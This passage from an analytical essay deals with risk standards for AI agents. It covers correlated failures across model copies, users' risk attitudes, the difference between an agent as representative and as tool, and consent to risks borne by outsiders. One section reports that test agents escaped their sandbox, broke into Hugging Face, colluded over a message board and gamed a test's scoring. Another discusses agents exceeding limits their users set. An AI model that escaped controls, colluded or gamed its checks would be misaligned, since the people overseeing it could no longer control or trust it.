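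Many people find that hard to defend. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes a 1988 paper by Lichtenstein and others, who thought decision makers have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. Lichtenstein was one of the psychologists who first mapped dread, so one can take public fears seriously and still reject the exponent.

Linnerooth-Buyer separates a dislike of large death tolls from a dislike of sharing one fate. Imagine 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year. If their risks are independent, like those of people with high cholesterol, about one will die. If a single event would kill either everyone or no one, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them die. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. An exponent of 2 would make the shared risk 1,000 times worse than one certain death (1,000² ÷ 1,000). But each person's chance of survival is the same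 in both cases, so if that is all they care about, they should pay the same to remove either risk.

People may also prefer to face their own separate risk rather than have one chance event decide everyone's fate. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks this preference may be easier to defend morally than the exponent, because it doesn't make a life more valuable when others are lost with it.

Large accidents can also be worse because they leave fewer people able to help. Neighbours can take in a family whose house burns down, but if the whole town burns down, there are no neighbours left to help, so each family suffers more. An estimate of expected harm can include this by giving every loss in a large accident a higher severity. No single exponent fits every case, because the extra harm depends on what is lost. A hundred hospitals that lose their records on the same day can't send patients to one another,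 whereas a traveller booked into the wrong seat is no worse off if the same thing happens to ninety-nine others.

### Accidents as signals

Slovic and colleagues objected to the exponent for a different reason, arguing that the number of deaths doesn't determine what an accident does to society. The formula would give Three Mile Island a cost of zero because it caused no immediate deaths, yet the reaction to the accident cost far more than the damage at the plant.

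They argued that the formula leaves out the information people gain from an accident. People learned nothing new about buses from the one in the survey that skidded on ice, but if a car crashes because its steering was badly designed, everyone who owns that model learns something about their own car.

A simple calculation shows how much a harmless accident can rationally change an estimate. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a control system will fail only once in 1,000 years, but think there is a 10 percent chance that it is badly designed and will fail once in ten years. Their expected failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.011 a year. In its first year, the system fails and nobody gets hurt. Such an early failure is 100 times more likely with the bad design, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a bad design rises from 10 to about 92 percent:

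0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.92

The expected failure rate is now about 0.092 a year, more than eight times higher than before, although the harm so far is nil.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that great effort and expense might be justified to prevent small but frightening reactor accidents. This argument is weaker than the one about information. If people overreact, some of the harm from an accident comes from their mistake, and a company could avoid that harm just as well by keeping the accident secret, which would destroy the information. Zeckhauser and Viscusi thought that people are especially likely to overestimate a risk after something has gone wrong if they hadn't recognised the risk before. They suggested checking the parts of the original estimate. If pipes break or operators make errors much more often than engineers had assumed, the estimate for a meltdown is probably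 too low as well. If the parts fail about as often as expected, the accident was probably bad luck.

### Many copies with the same fault

Agents are more like the car with bad steering than the bus on ice, because thousands of people may use copies of one model, and a fault in the model is in every copy.

Suppose 100,000 people use an agent, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of losing all her files to it. On average, one user a day loses her files. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than ten users lose their files on the same day is about one in 100 million. The developer soon learns how often the agent fails and can help each victim.

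Now suppose that all the risk comes from one hidden fault, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of hitting all users at once. Each user's risk and the average number of losses are unchanged. But there is a 99 percent chance that three years will pass without a failure, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the fault isn't there. If it does strike, 100,000 people will need help at the same time. Railway's staff restored PocketOS's data within half an hour of getting in touch with Crane. At half an hour each, 100,000 restorations would take 50,000 hours of work.

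Catastrophic potential is a sound reason for a stricter threshold, whether or not anyone dreads the agent. A limit on each user's risk would not be enough, because that risk can be the same whether faults harm users separately or many at once. Setting the threshold also requires estimating how many users one fault could harm.

Most real agents probably fall in between, because copies of a model work with different tools, files and instructions. Linnerooth-Buyer describes an intermediate case, a drug with a 90 percent chance of being safe and a 10 percent chance of giving each patient a 1 in 100 risk of cancer. An update to an agent could be like that drug. It will probably be harmless, but if it has a fault, a small share of users will suffer in the same week.

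A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to 1,000 users first. If someone notices the fault before the other 99,000 get the update, at most 1,000 people lose their files. This doesn't work for a fault that stays dormant in every copy until something triggers it, such as a particular date or planted text on a popular website. Users then need limits that don't depend on the model, such as a bank's cap on daily transfers.

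### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. The agents got around the environment's controls and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. None of these agents was acting for a user, so we can infer little from the break-in about how often an agent that books hotels will do harm.

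The incident is better evidence about whether copies of an agent fail separately. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had worked out a cheat for the whole test, and they then spent days collaborating on ways to make the scoring software accept it. The sandboxes should have kept the agents apart, but one agent's discoveries could reach the others. The agents didn't all behave alike, though. A reader's comment on the paper quotes a passage in which one agent recognised another's activity as malicious and refused to take part.

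OpenAI also reports smaller, earlier incidents. In May, its agents used Artifactory, an internal store of software, to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. A formula based on the size of the harm would have given these events almost no weight, but they were valuable warnings because the agents later escaped through another flaw in the same software.

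The break-in caused alarm and prompted requests for information. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described an agent that "ran amok" during a security test. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". An executive at the technology company Presidio called the incident "extremely scary". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

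Zeckhauser and Viscusi's check on the parts of an estimate helps show how widely the incident should change risk estimates. Isolation was weaker than OpenAI had assumed, and agents in separate sandboxes were not independent. A developer that assumes strong isolation or independent agents in a product should revise its estimates. The safeguards missing from the test are less relevant to products, which normally have them. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about a test in which its other controls had just failed.

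### What people say they want

Several recent surveys suggest that the public wants AI to be very safe, but they mostly cover AI in general. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. The article doesn't give the exact question. The "4,000 times" in its title compares aviation with forecasts of catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks, not with the mistakes of an assistant that reads email.

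An aviation standard could also be extremely strict or quite lax, depending on whether it applies to a task or to a year. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, so someone who takes four flights a year has a yearly risk of 1 in 7.5 million. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day gives it 7,300 a year. If each task carried the same risk as a flight, her yearly risk would be about 1 in 4,100, slightly higher than the 1 in 5,000 that Zeckhauser and Viscusi gave for Americans dying in car accidents.

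Survey respondents can also ask for safety without giving anything up for it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, 80 percent of respondents to an American poll agreed that environmental improvements must continue "regardless of cost", which few would accept if they knew the cost. Noetel's other questions are better because they state what respondents would give up for safety. Eighty percent of the Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers suggest a real aversion to catastrophe, though a respondent gives up less today by delaying future technology than by losing a tool she already uses.

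American voters seem to want safeguards more than a ban. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, most of whom preferred measures for deploying advanced AI safely to an outright ban or no rules. Experts can be worried too. In a survey of national security professionals described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. That majority includes people who find the present risk just tolerable, so it doesn't follow that most of the professionals think it too high.

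The survey closest to the subject of agents is about AI that makes decisions about people. Researchers led by a Rutgers University team surveyed 5,154 American adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. About half (45 to 54 percent, depending on the decision) wanted no AI involved at all. The sample matched the population on features such as age and region, but it wasn't random.

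Daily AI users were almost as worried about AI as Americans overall, at 48 percent compared with half. When Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 percent right and the whole sample 48 percent, about what they would have scored by guessing. The share of Americans who were angry about AI had risen from 19 to 30 percent since late 2024, but news of the break-in came out partway through the survey, so the overall figures can't show whether the news contributed to the rise.

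To find out whether people want a stricter threshold for agents that could fail for everyone at once, a pollster would have to ask them to compare two agents that pose the same risk to each customer. One might wipe a single customer's files each day, while the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of wiping the files of all 100,000 customers. The pollster would explain that each customer's risk is the same and then ask how much people would pay to be rid of each agent. If they would still pay more to be rid of the second, they object to the shared failure itself, and are not acting on a mistaken belief that it is more likely to hurt them.

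## Should an agent take the risks its user would take?

A traveller asks her agent to save money on a flight. It can book today and save 100 dollars for certain, or wait for a sale that has a 50 percent chance of saving her 250 dollars and otherwise saves nothing. Waiting saves 125 dollars on average (0.5 × 250), so an agent that considers only the average will wait. Many travellers would book today, even if they agreed about the odds. Their risk attitude, or willingness to give up a safer outcome for the chance of a better one, differs from the agent's.

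We can measure her attitude to risk by lowering the sure saving until she no longer cares which option she gets. If that happens at 80 dollars, she is risk averse, because she would give up 45 of the 125 dollars, or 36 percent, to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent at 125 dollars, and a risk-seeking person at a higher amount.

People with the same tastes and information can reasonably differ in how much risk they take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three reports for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of two diners who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Each has a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One diner tries for it while the other books the mediocre one, and it is hard to say that either has made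 a mistake. The reports also describe experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse, depending on the conditions.

Some theorists think that only choosing the higher average is rational, partly because it does better in the long run. Suppose an agent faces the flight choice 100 times for a company. Booking at once saves 10,000 dollars. Waiting saves 12,500 on average, and there is only about a 2 percent chance that fewer than 40 of the 100 sales happen and it saves less than 10,000. The company should almost certainly wait, unless the sales all depend on one event, such as a rise in fuel prices. A traveller who flies once a year doesn't make the choice often enough for the results to average out. But her agent may give her many more chances to make small gambles, and then she might want it to take more risk than she would in a single choice.

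An agent that must either book now or wait can't avoid having a risk attitude. Always choosing the option with the higher average outcome is also a risk attitude, and most people don't share it.

### Representative or tool

Clatterbuck and her co-authors compare two models of an agent's relationship to its user. In the first, the agent is the user's representative (they call it a "proxy") and should learn and follow the user's attitude to risk. In the second, the agent is a tool. The developer fixes the agent's attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits, and the user chooses from a menu or declines the product.

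The representative model fits an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name. Other people will take its commitments as the user's, so if it accepts deadlines she would consider reckless, it misrepresents her. She can also more easily take responsibility for what it does if she would have done much the same. Overriding her attitude to risk for her own good is paternalistic and needs a justification, even if she ends up richer.

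The first argument for the tool model is that savers who always make the safe choice tend to retire with less. In hypothetical portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, 10,000 dollars invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about 390,000 dollars in the conservative version and 892,000 in the aggressive one. The largest loss in that period was 14 percent for the conservative portfolio and 44 percent for the aggressive one. An agent may also know more than its user. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to hand over particular kinds of decision to an agent whose values only moderately match one's own, if the agent's better information brings large enough gains.

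A fixed attitude to risk is also easier to test. A developer that offers three travel agents can publish how many flights each one's users miss and how long they wait in airports. If a million agents each copy a different user, the developer has no comparable record for any of them.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), considers three possible rules for choosing for someone else: use any reasonable attitude to risk, use one that morality or rationality requires, or defer to the other person's attitude. The representative model requires deferring to the user, while the tool model is compatible with either of the other two rules. Compromises are also possible, such as deferring to the user within limits or starting from a default that the user can partly adjust.

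Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool model overall, but choosing a model for each type of action seems better, because one agent may be both a representative and a tool. It represents the traveller when it negotiates with her landlord, but when it picks an airline, she probably cares more about arriving on time for a good price than about whether it reasons as she would.

### Finding out what the user wants

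An agent that follows its user's attitude to risk must first learn it. It can watch what she does, ask her to describe it, or offer her hypothetical gambles.

Watching the user shows her real choices, but a log of bookings may not show which alternatives she noticed. If she took the 6 a.m. flight, she may never have seen the one at 9. Hypothetical gambles show every option, but Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, especially when the stakes were high. Which people appear most cautious also depends on the questioning method.

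A single number may not describe a person's attitude to risk. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In both choices, taking the riskier option means giving up an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so anyone who weighs each prize by its probability should take the riskier option both times or neither time.

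Broad questions about risk predict behaviour better than one might expect. Dohmen and colleagues asked 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the ratings predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. But people's attitudes to risk in different areas of life correlated at only about 0.5, so their answers about driving account for about a quarter of the variation in their answers about money.

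Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose asking this one question and sorting users into five classes. An AI travel agent would get a user who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and a user who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent could then adjust to each user's actual bookings, but the developer shouldn't apply what the agent learns about a user's flights to her savings.

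A later experiment suggests that an agent can learn more about a person's attitude to risk from their choices than from their written instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of gambles and write instructions for an AI agent. The participants then faced 13 new pairs, one of which would determine a real payment, and the agent predicted their choices. It was right 65 percent of the time when it knew nothing about the person, 71 percent with the written instructions and 74 percent with the earlier choices. Two carefully selected earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions from a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73 percent, so the main problem seems to be that people struggle to put their attitudes into words.

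Even the best-informed agent was wrong about a quarter of the time, and most of its success came from information about what people in general choose. When one agent was more accurate than the other, only 56 percent of participants picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance.

The new gambles closely resembled the old ones, so this experiment doesn't show that someone's choices between gambles reveal how she wants an agent to handle her career or health. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) asked 254 people to describe risky dilemmas from their own lives and rate two pieces of advice on each. Answers to a survey about risky activities predicted who preferred the bolder advice, but choices between small gambles did not. A booking agent could therefore learn a lot from past bookings, while a general assistant should probably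 start with what its user says about herself.

Her words and choices may also conflict. Suppose she says she hates risk but always books 40-minute connections. She may be bolder than she admits, or she may not know how often people miss such connections. The agent could tell her the odds and ask. If it doesn't, whether it follows her words or her choices may depend on which vendor's model it uses, and she may not know it. Ellis and Huang found that when a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent.

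Guessing a user's risk tolerance from age, sex or nationality is easier, but it stereotypes people and may be inaccurate. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two older OpenAI models the demographic details of people in four cities. Both models predicted more cautious choices than those people had made.

### The attitude already in the model

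If the user gives no instructions about risk, the agent falls back on whatever attitude its training produced. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios and fitted the choices to a formula:

V = μ − βR

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return, R measures its risk, and β is the model's aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but the highest β was nearly four times the lowest, so two customers who made the same request to different vendors could get quite different portfolios. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and their choices might be more consistent with it.

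Fish and colleagues tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough to score. These were slightly more risk averse than people and varied less. For small gambles, they often calculated the average payoff of each option and chose the higher one. They disagreed when the stakes were higher. Given a choice between a certain 30,000 dollars and a 1 percent chance of 10 million, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the sure payment. A user therefore can't infer much about how her agent would handle her savings from how it handles small purchases.

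The models' own attitudes also affected their advice. For each extra point a model scored on a seven-point survey of risk-taking, it recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. An extra point on the user's own score raised the rate by about 3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The two estimates are too close and too uncertain to show that the user's attitude matters less than the model's. The models also saw only the user's description of the dilemma, not her survey answers, so they had little chance to adapt to her.

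### Telling an agent to be careful

Models respond to explicit instructions about risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave copies of a Llama model cautious, neutral or bold personas and had them play a foraging game in which larger rewards came with a greater chance of attack by a predator. Their measured attitudes to risk followed the intended order, from cautious to bold.

Getting the amount of risk tolerance right is harder. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes trial runs of a market in which agents told to have a low risk tolerance rarely traded. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), researchers told models to be risk averse or risk seeking in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In these auctions, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her can't do better than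 bid that amount, whatever her attitude to risk. But the models told to be risk averse bid too little, and Claude bid too much when told to seek risk. A user who writes "be careful" may therefore get an agent that does its job worse without protecting her from anything.

Training can be more precise. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on portfolios that weren't in its training data. That result covers one model and one kind of choice, but it suggests that a developer could build a menu of agents with known attitudes, as the tool model requires.

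Neither instructions nor training of this kind will help if the agent gets the odds wrong. A cautious agent will still book a 40-minute connection if it believes that 2 percent of travellers miss it when the true figure is 20 percent. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes measuring a model's perception of risk separately from its willingness to take it. A developer needs both measurements because a bad forecast has to be corrected with better information rather than more caution.

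### When a forbidden gamble wins

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to take the sure 100 dollars, but it waits for the sale anyway. The sale happens, and she saves 250 dollars. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a more serious case, in which a cautious client learns that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. She could have lost everything, but the bet left her slightly richer.

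Whether she has lost anything depends on why she is cautious. If caution is only her strategy for getting money, she has what she wanted. If she also doesn't want people gambling with her savings, she has lost something that the profit doesn't replace. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether the adviser has wronged her. That may also depend on whether she consented.

It seems clear that the adviser wronged his client by going beyond the limits she set on his use of her money. A neighbour who takes your car without asking has wronged you even if he returns it with a full tank. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, looks for a justification that the affected person can accept however the gamble turns out. The adviser can't meet this test by saying that the gamble worked, because he could say so only if he won. Hecht finds bold choices easier to justify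 when every option is bad. For example, if a user is stranded overnight and can't be reached, her agent might reasonably try for a standby seat when the alternative is the airport floor.

Developers should therefore count a forbidden gamble as a failure even when it succeeds. If an agent repeatedly takes a forbidden 1 in 1,000 risk of emptying a user's account, a developer who records only losses will miss almost all of these failures.

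An agent can also be too cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs everyone's permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also deprive people of something they value, the chance of a gain, and that assuming losses matter more is already risk averse.

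Both arguments have some force, and the choice between them depends partly on the stakes. In the flight example, a cautious default costs 25 dollars on average, and the worst outcome is only a missed saving. With a retirement account, a mistake may be impossible to repair, so caution makes more sense. The agent can also ask the user in such cases, and people seem to want it to. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a survey of more than a thousand people, in which about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if they are slower.

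### What professionals owe

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish recklessness from negligence. Someone who drives knowing his brakes are bad is reckless, while someone who never has them checked is negligent. A developer is therefore negligent if it never tests how its agent handles risk, and reckless if it finds a serious danger and releases the agent without adequate precautions.

The point at which a bold attitude to risk becomes reckless depends on the stakes and the task. An agent that puts all of a user's savings into lottery tickets is clearly reckless, because the likely result is ruin and the average return is poor. It is harder to say what a developer should do if the user understands this and still wants the tickets.

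Human professionals don't always defer to a client's attitude to risk. A doctor doesn't have to order every test an anxious patient wants, or perform a dangerous operation because the patient is willing to risk it. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it. When the choice is among reasonable treatments, the patient's attitude should count for more. Zhou (2026) argues in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis on medical AI, that only deference is appropriate once the patient's attitude is known.

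Trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit, have stricter duties. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, requires them to invest with reasonable care, skill and caution. Courts judge their decisions by the circumstances at the time, so an investment can be reckless even if it succeeds.

A developer can refuse to offer an agent that will gamble a user's life savings. But it should tell users where the limit is, as an adviser would when turning down a client. If the agent accepts an instruction to take a large risk but secretly takes a smaller one, the user won't know to look elsewhere.

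### Whose losses

A user's willingness to take risks can justify losses to her, as long as she knows roughly what could go wrong, has a real alternative and can withdraw. If she likes tight connections and misses one, she has little reason to complain. But a friend on the same booking would miss the flight too, and her willingness to take risks doesn't justify his loss.

A user's caution can be just as dangerous to other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose passenger is very anxious about being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Driving at that speed faithfully follows her attitude to risk but endangers everyone else on the road.

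A loss often falls on both the user and someone else. One participant in Fish and colleagues' experiment was thinking of paying to retrain for a new career, and worried that failure would waste money and also affect their wife. The participant's willingness to gamble can justify their own share of that loss, but their wife's share needs her agreement or some other reason why it is fair for her to bear it.

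## Who may consent to risks that fall on other people?

A developer about to release an agent can't consult everyone whose files, money or reputation it might damage, and most of them will never hear of the agent. Requiring consent for every risk to another person would also rule out driving, because every car adds a little to the danger for pedestrians. But if consent didn't matter at all, a majority could impose risks on a few people whenever it gained more than they lost.

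Philosophers and risk analysts have proposed several rules between these extremes, and an invented example helps to compare them. An agent tidies shared online folders and saves each of its million users $10 worth of time, but a fault in it destroys files in an old format. The developer knows from tests that 100 freelancers, who share folders with users but don't use the agent, would each lose work worth $10,000. The users gain $10 million and the freelancers lose $1 million, so the net gain is $9 million.

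Now suppose the fault affects people at random instead. Ten million outsiders share folders with users, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing work worth 10,000 dollars, an expected loss of 10 cents per person. About 100 of them will still lose their work, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis converts every gain and loss into money and adds them up. The release passes in both cases because the total is the same.

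*A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Shrader-Frechette, 2005) explains that analysts measure a change's effect on each person by finding the sum of money that would leave her as well off as she was before. In one example, a university wants to build a garage and raise its yearly parking fee by 200 dollars. Susan, who has to look presentable for a job off campus, would be 100 dollars better off even after paying the higher fee. Sally, who lives on her savings and doesn't mind muddy parking lots, would be 200 dollars worse off. If they were the only students, the total would be minus 100 dollars and the university shouldn't build the garage.

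The usual ethical defence of the method is that when the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Each user of the agent could pay 1 dollar, which would cover the freelancers' losses and leave the user with 9. But Fischhoff pointed out that the winners don't have to pay. The losers may never have heard the argument, and they may not win often enough in other decisions to make up for losing in this one. He wrote that someone with even "a mildly cynical view" of how society shares its wealth would expect the same people to lose repeatedly.

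Shrader-Frechette agrees that analysts often use the method badly, but denies that the method itself is at fault. Critics who would rather rely on wisdom or intuition don't say whose intuition to follow when people disagree, and reasonable people give up a method only when they have a better one. Analysts can also give extra weight to losses that fall unfairly or on the worst off, instead of counting every dollar equally. In the agent example, any weight above 10 on the freelancers' losses would reverse the result. Groups with different values can also prepare rival analyses, as they have done in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

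This is a good defence of calculation, but why the weight should be 11 and not 9 is an ethical question that we can't settle by doing the sums. Shrader-Frechette also mentions the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's suggestion that violating someone's rights could count as an infinite loss. That would protect the 100 freelancers, but it would also forbid any agent with even a tiny chance of violating a right, since a tiny fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.

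### From a right to a fair exchange

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, raised the same difficulty in terms of rights, asking how low the probability of a harm can be before imposing the risk no longer violates the rights of the person who might suffer it. The obvious answer, a cut-off, is hard to justify on the traditional view of rights. That view sets no lower limit on the size of a harm, since stealing even a penny violates rights, so it can't easily justify a lower limit on probability. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can explain where the cut-off should be.

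Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, keeps the right not to be put at risk by others but asks when other considerations override it. A greater benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because that again allows one person to suffer for another's gain. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk is too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car and so could stop all traffic. But she may gain from an arrangement that lets her and other people drive, even though they endanger one another. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, one person lives beside a factory and buys the products of a second factory across the country, while somebody who lives beside the second factory buys the products of the first.

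An exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. He therefore allows exposing a person to a risk only within a social system of risk-taking that leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the benefits.

Under this rule, the 100 known freelancers could reject the agent unless similar risks to other people bring each of them benefits worth more than 10,000 dollars. The random case is less clear. Suppose each of 20 such agents imposes an expected loss of 10 cents on every person and saves its own users 10 dollars. Someone who uses one agent gains 8 dollars overall, while a neighbour who uses none loses 2. The neighbour may also benefit from lower prices, but whether the rule permits the agents then depends on how much of the economy counts as part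 of the "system". If the whole economy counts, nearly everyone gains overall and almost any agent passes, but if only agents count, one person who never uses them can block them all.

Hansson also gives an example of why totals are not enough. A gas leak in a chemical factory needs immediate repair. If the manager sends in the only qualified repairman, the repairman has a 90 percent chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten will die. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman. That is debatable, because about nine more people would die on average, and they have rights too. But the manager can ask the repairman whether he is willing to go, and has no time to ask 10,000 neighbours.

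### A benefit for every member of society

Fischhoff's proposal is stricter than Hansson's because it judges each technology separately. A technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks "for every member of society". The 100 freelancers would not benefit, and neither would the ten million outsiders, who each face an expected loss of 10 cents and get nothing in return. However, Fischhoff would first set aside any risk so small that people would want nothing for bearing it, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10,000 dollars might qualify. A regulator would then have to track the combined risk, because 100 agents that each pass with this risk would together cost every outsider 10 dollars on average.

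Fischhoff gives several reasons why it wouldn't work to apply the criterion in the most direct way, by asking everyone whether the technology is acceptable to them. Some technologies expose everybody on the planet, and people need long interviews to work out what they think. Just contacting ten million outsiders, at a dollar each, would use up everything the agent's users gain. The effects are also hard to trace, since a risk may lower prices or taxes for the people who bear it, or make them anxious. And people who had to give an opinion on every technology would have no time to consider any of them carefully.

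People who could veto a technology would also have a reason to hold out for more money. If 99 of the freelancers accepted 10,000 dollars each, the last could demand up to 9.01 million dollars before the users would be better off without the agent. Finally, no policy could satisfy both people who dread every risk and people who hardly notice any.

Fischhoff therefore makes some compromises. A sample of citizens, with time and help to think, would set general rules about which benefits make up for which risks, and a regulator would apply the rules to each technology. The rules should express what people would accept if they had no veto to exploit and nobody could pressure them. He compares this to the compulsory purchase of land for a road, where the owner can't refuse but gets a fair price. The standard also leaves out people with unreasonable attitudes to risk, such as someone who would risk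 malnutrition to avoid traces of pesticide, or someone who routinely passes up free chances to be safer. The citizens may consider only the effects that the law allows the regulator to consider.

These compromises make the criterion workable but less protective, because "every member of society" comes to mean every member whose values a panel considers reasonable. A panel may already have set a price for a freelancer's lost manuscript, even if she wouldn't have sold it at any price. Fischhoff accepts this and says openly that some people will get less than they usually demand.

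### Actual, implied and hypothetical consent

Consent distinguishes employment from servitude and life-saving surgery from assault, as the philosopher Douglas MacLean notes in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2012). In *Risk and Consent* (1982), he argued that consent is also the most promising way to justify central decisions about risk, but that nobody can get actual consent from very large numbers of people. He described three models of consent, each able to justify more decisions than the one before but also more controversial. Moving from actual to implied to hypothetical consent involves the same trade-off.

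Actual consent is practical when the developer knows who will be harmed. Suppose an agent's release would harm 100 known freelancers who keep files in an old format. The developer could write to them and offer to pay for their consent, or let them convert their files before the release. If some demand millions, it can program the agent to skip those files. A developer who could easily take any of these steps has little excuse for releasing the agent without doing so.

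Implied consent would have to come from something the outsiders did. A freelancer who shares a folder with a client probably accepts that the client may delete a file by mistake. It's much harder to argue that she has accepted the mistakes of an agent she doesn't know about, and she has no chance to withdraw from that risk.

Hypothetical consent depends on what people would agree to under fair conditions, for example if they didn't know whether they would be users or outsiders. The average gain is about 9 dollars across all 1,000,100 people with 100 known losers, and about 82 cents across 11 million people in the random case. Someone who considers only the average would agree to both, as the economist John Harsanyi's approach suggests. But people who guard against the worst position, as the philosopher John Rawls recommended for the basic rules of society, might refuse both because that position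 is a loss of 10,000 dollars. Hansson concludes that hypothetical consent can't settle such questions until its defenders show that people with different attitudes to risk would still agree.

Even if everyone affected would agree to a policy, they haven't actually agreed to it. A freelancer who would have accepted it under fair conditions still has the right to complain. Hypothetical consent is an argument that the policy is fair, and it should persuade her only if the argument is good.

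### Before the harm or after it

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that each person can object only on her own behalf, so small gains to many people don't add up to one large gain. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. For example, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because he would lose far more than any one of them.

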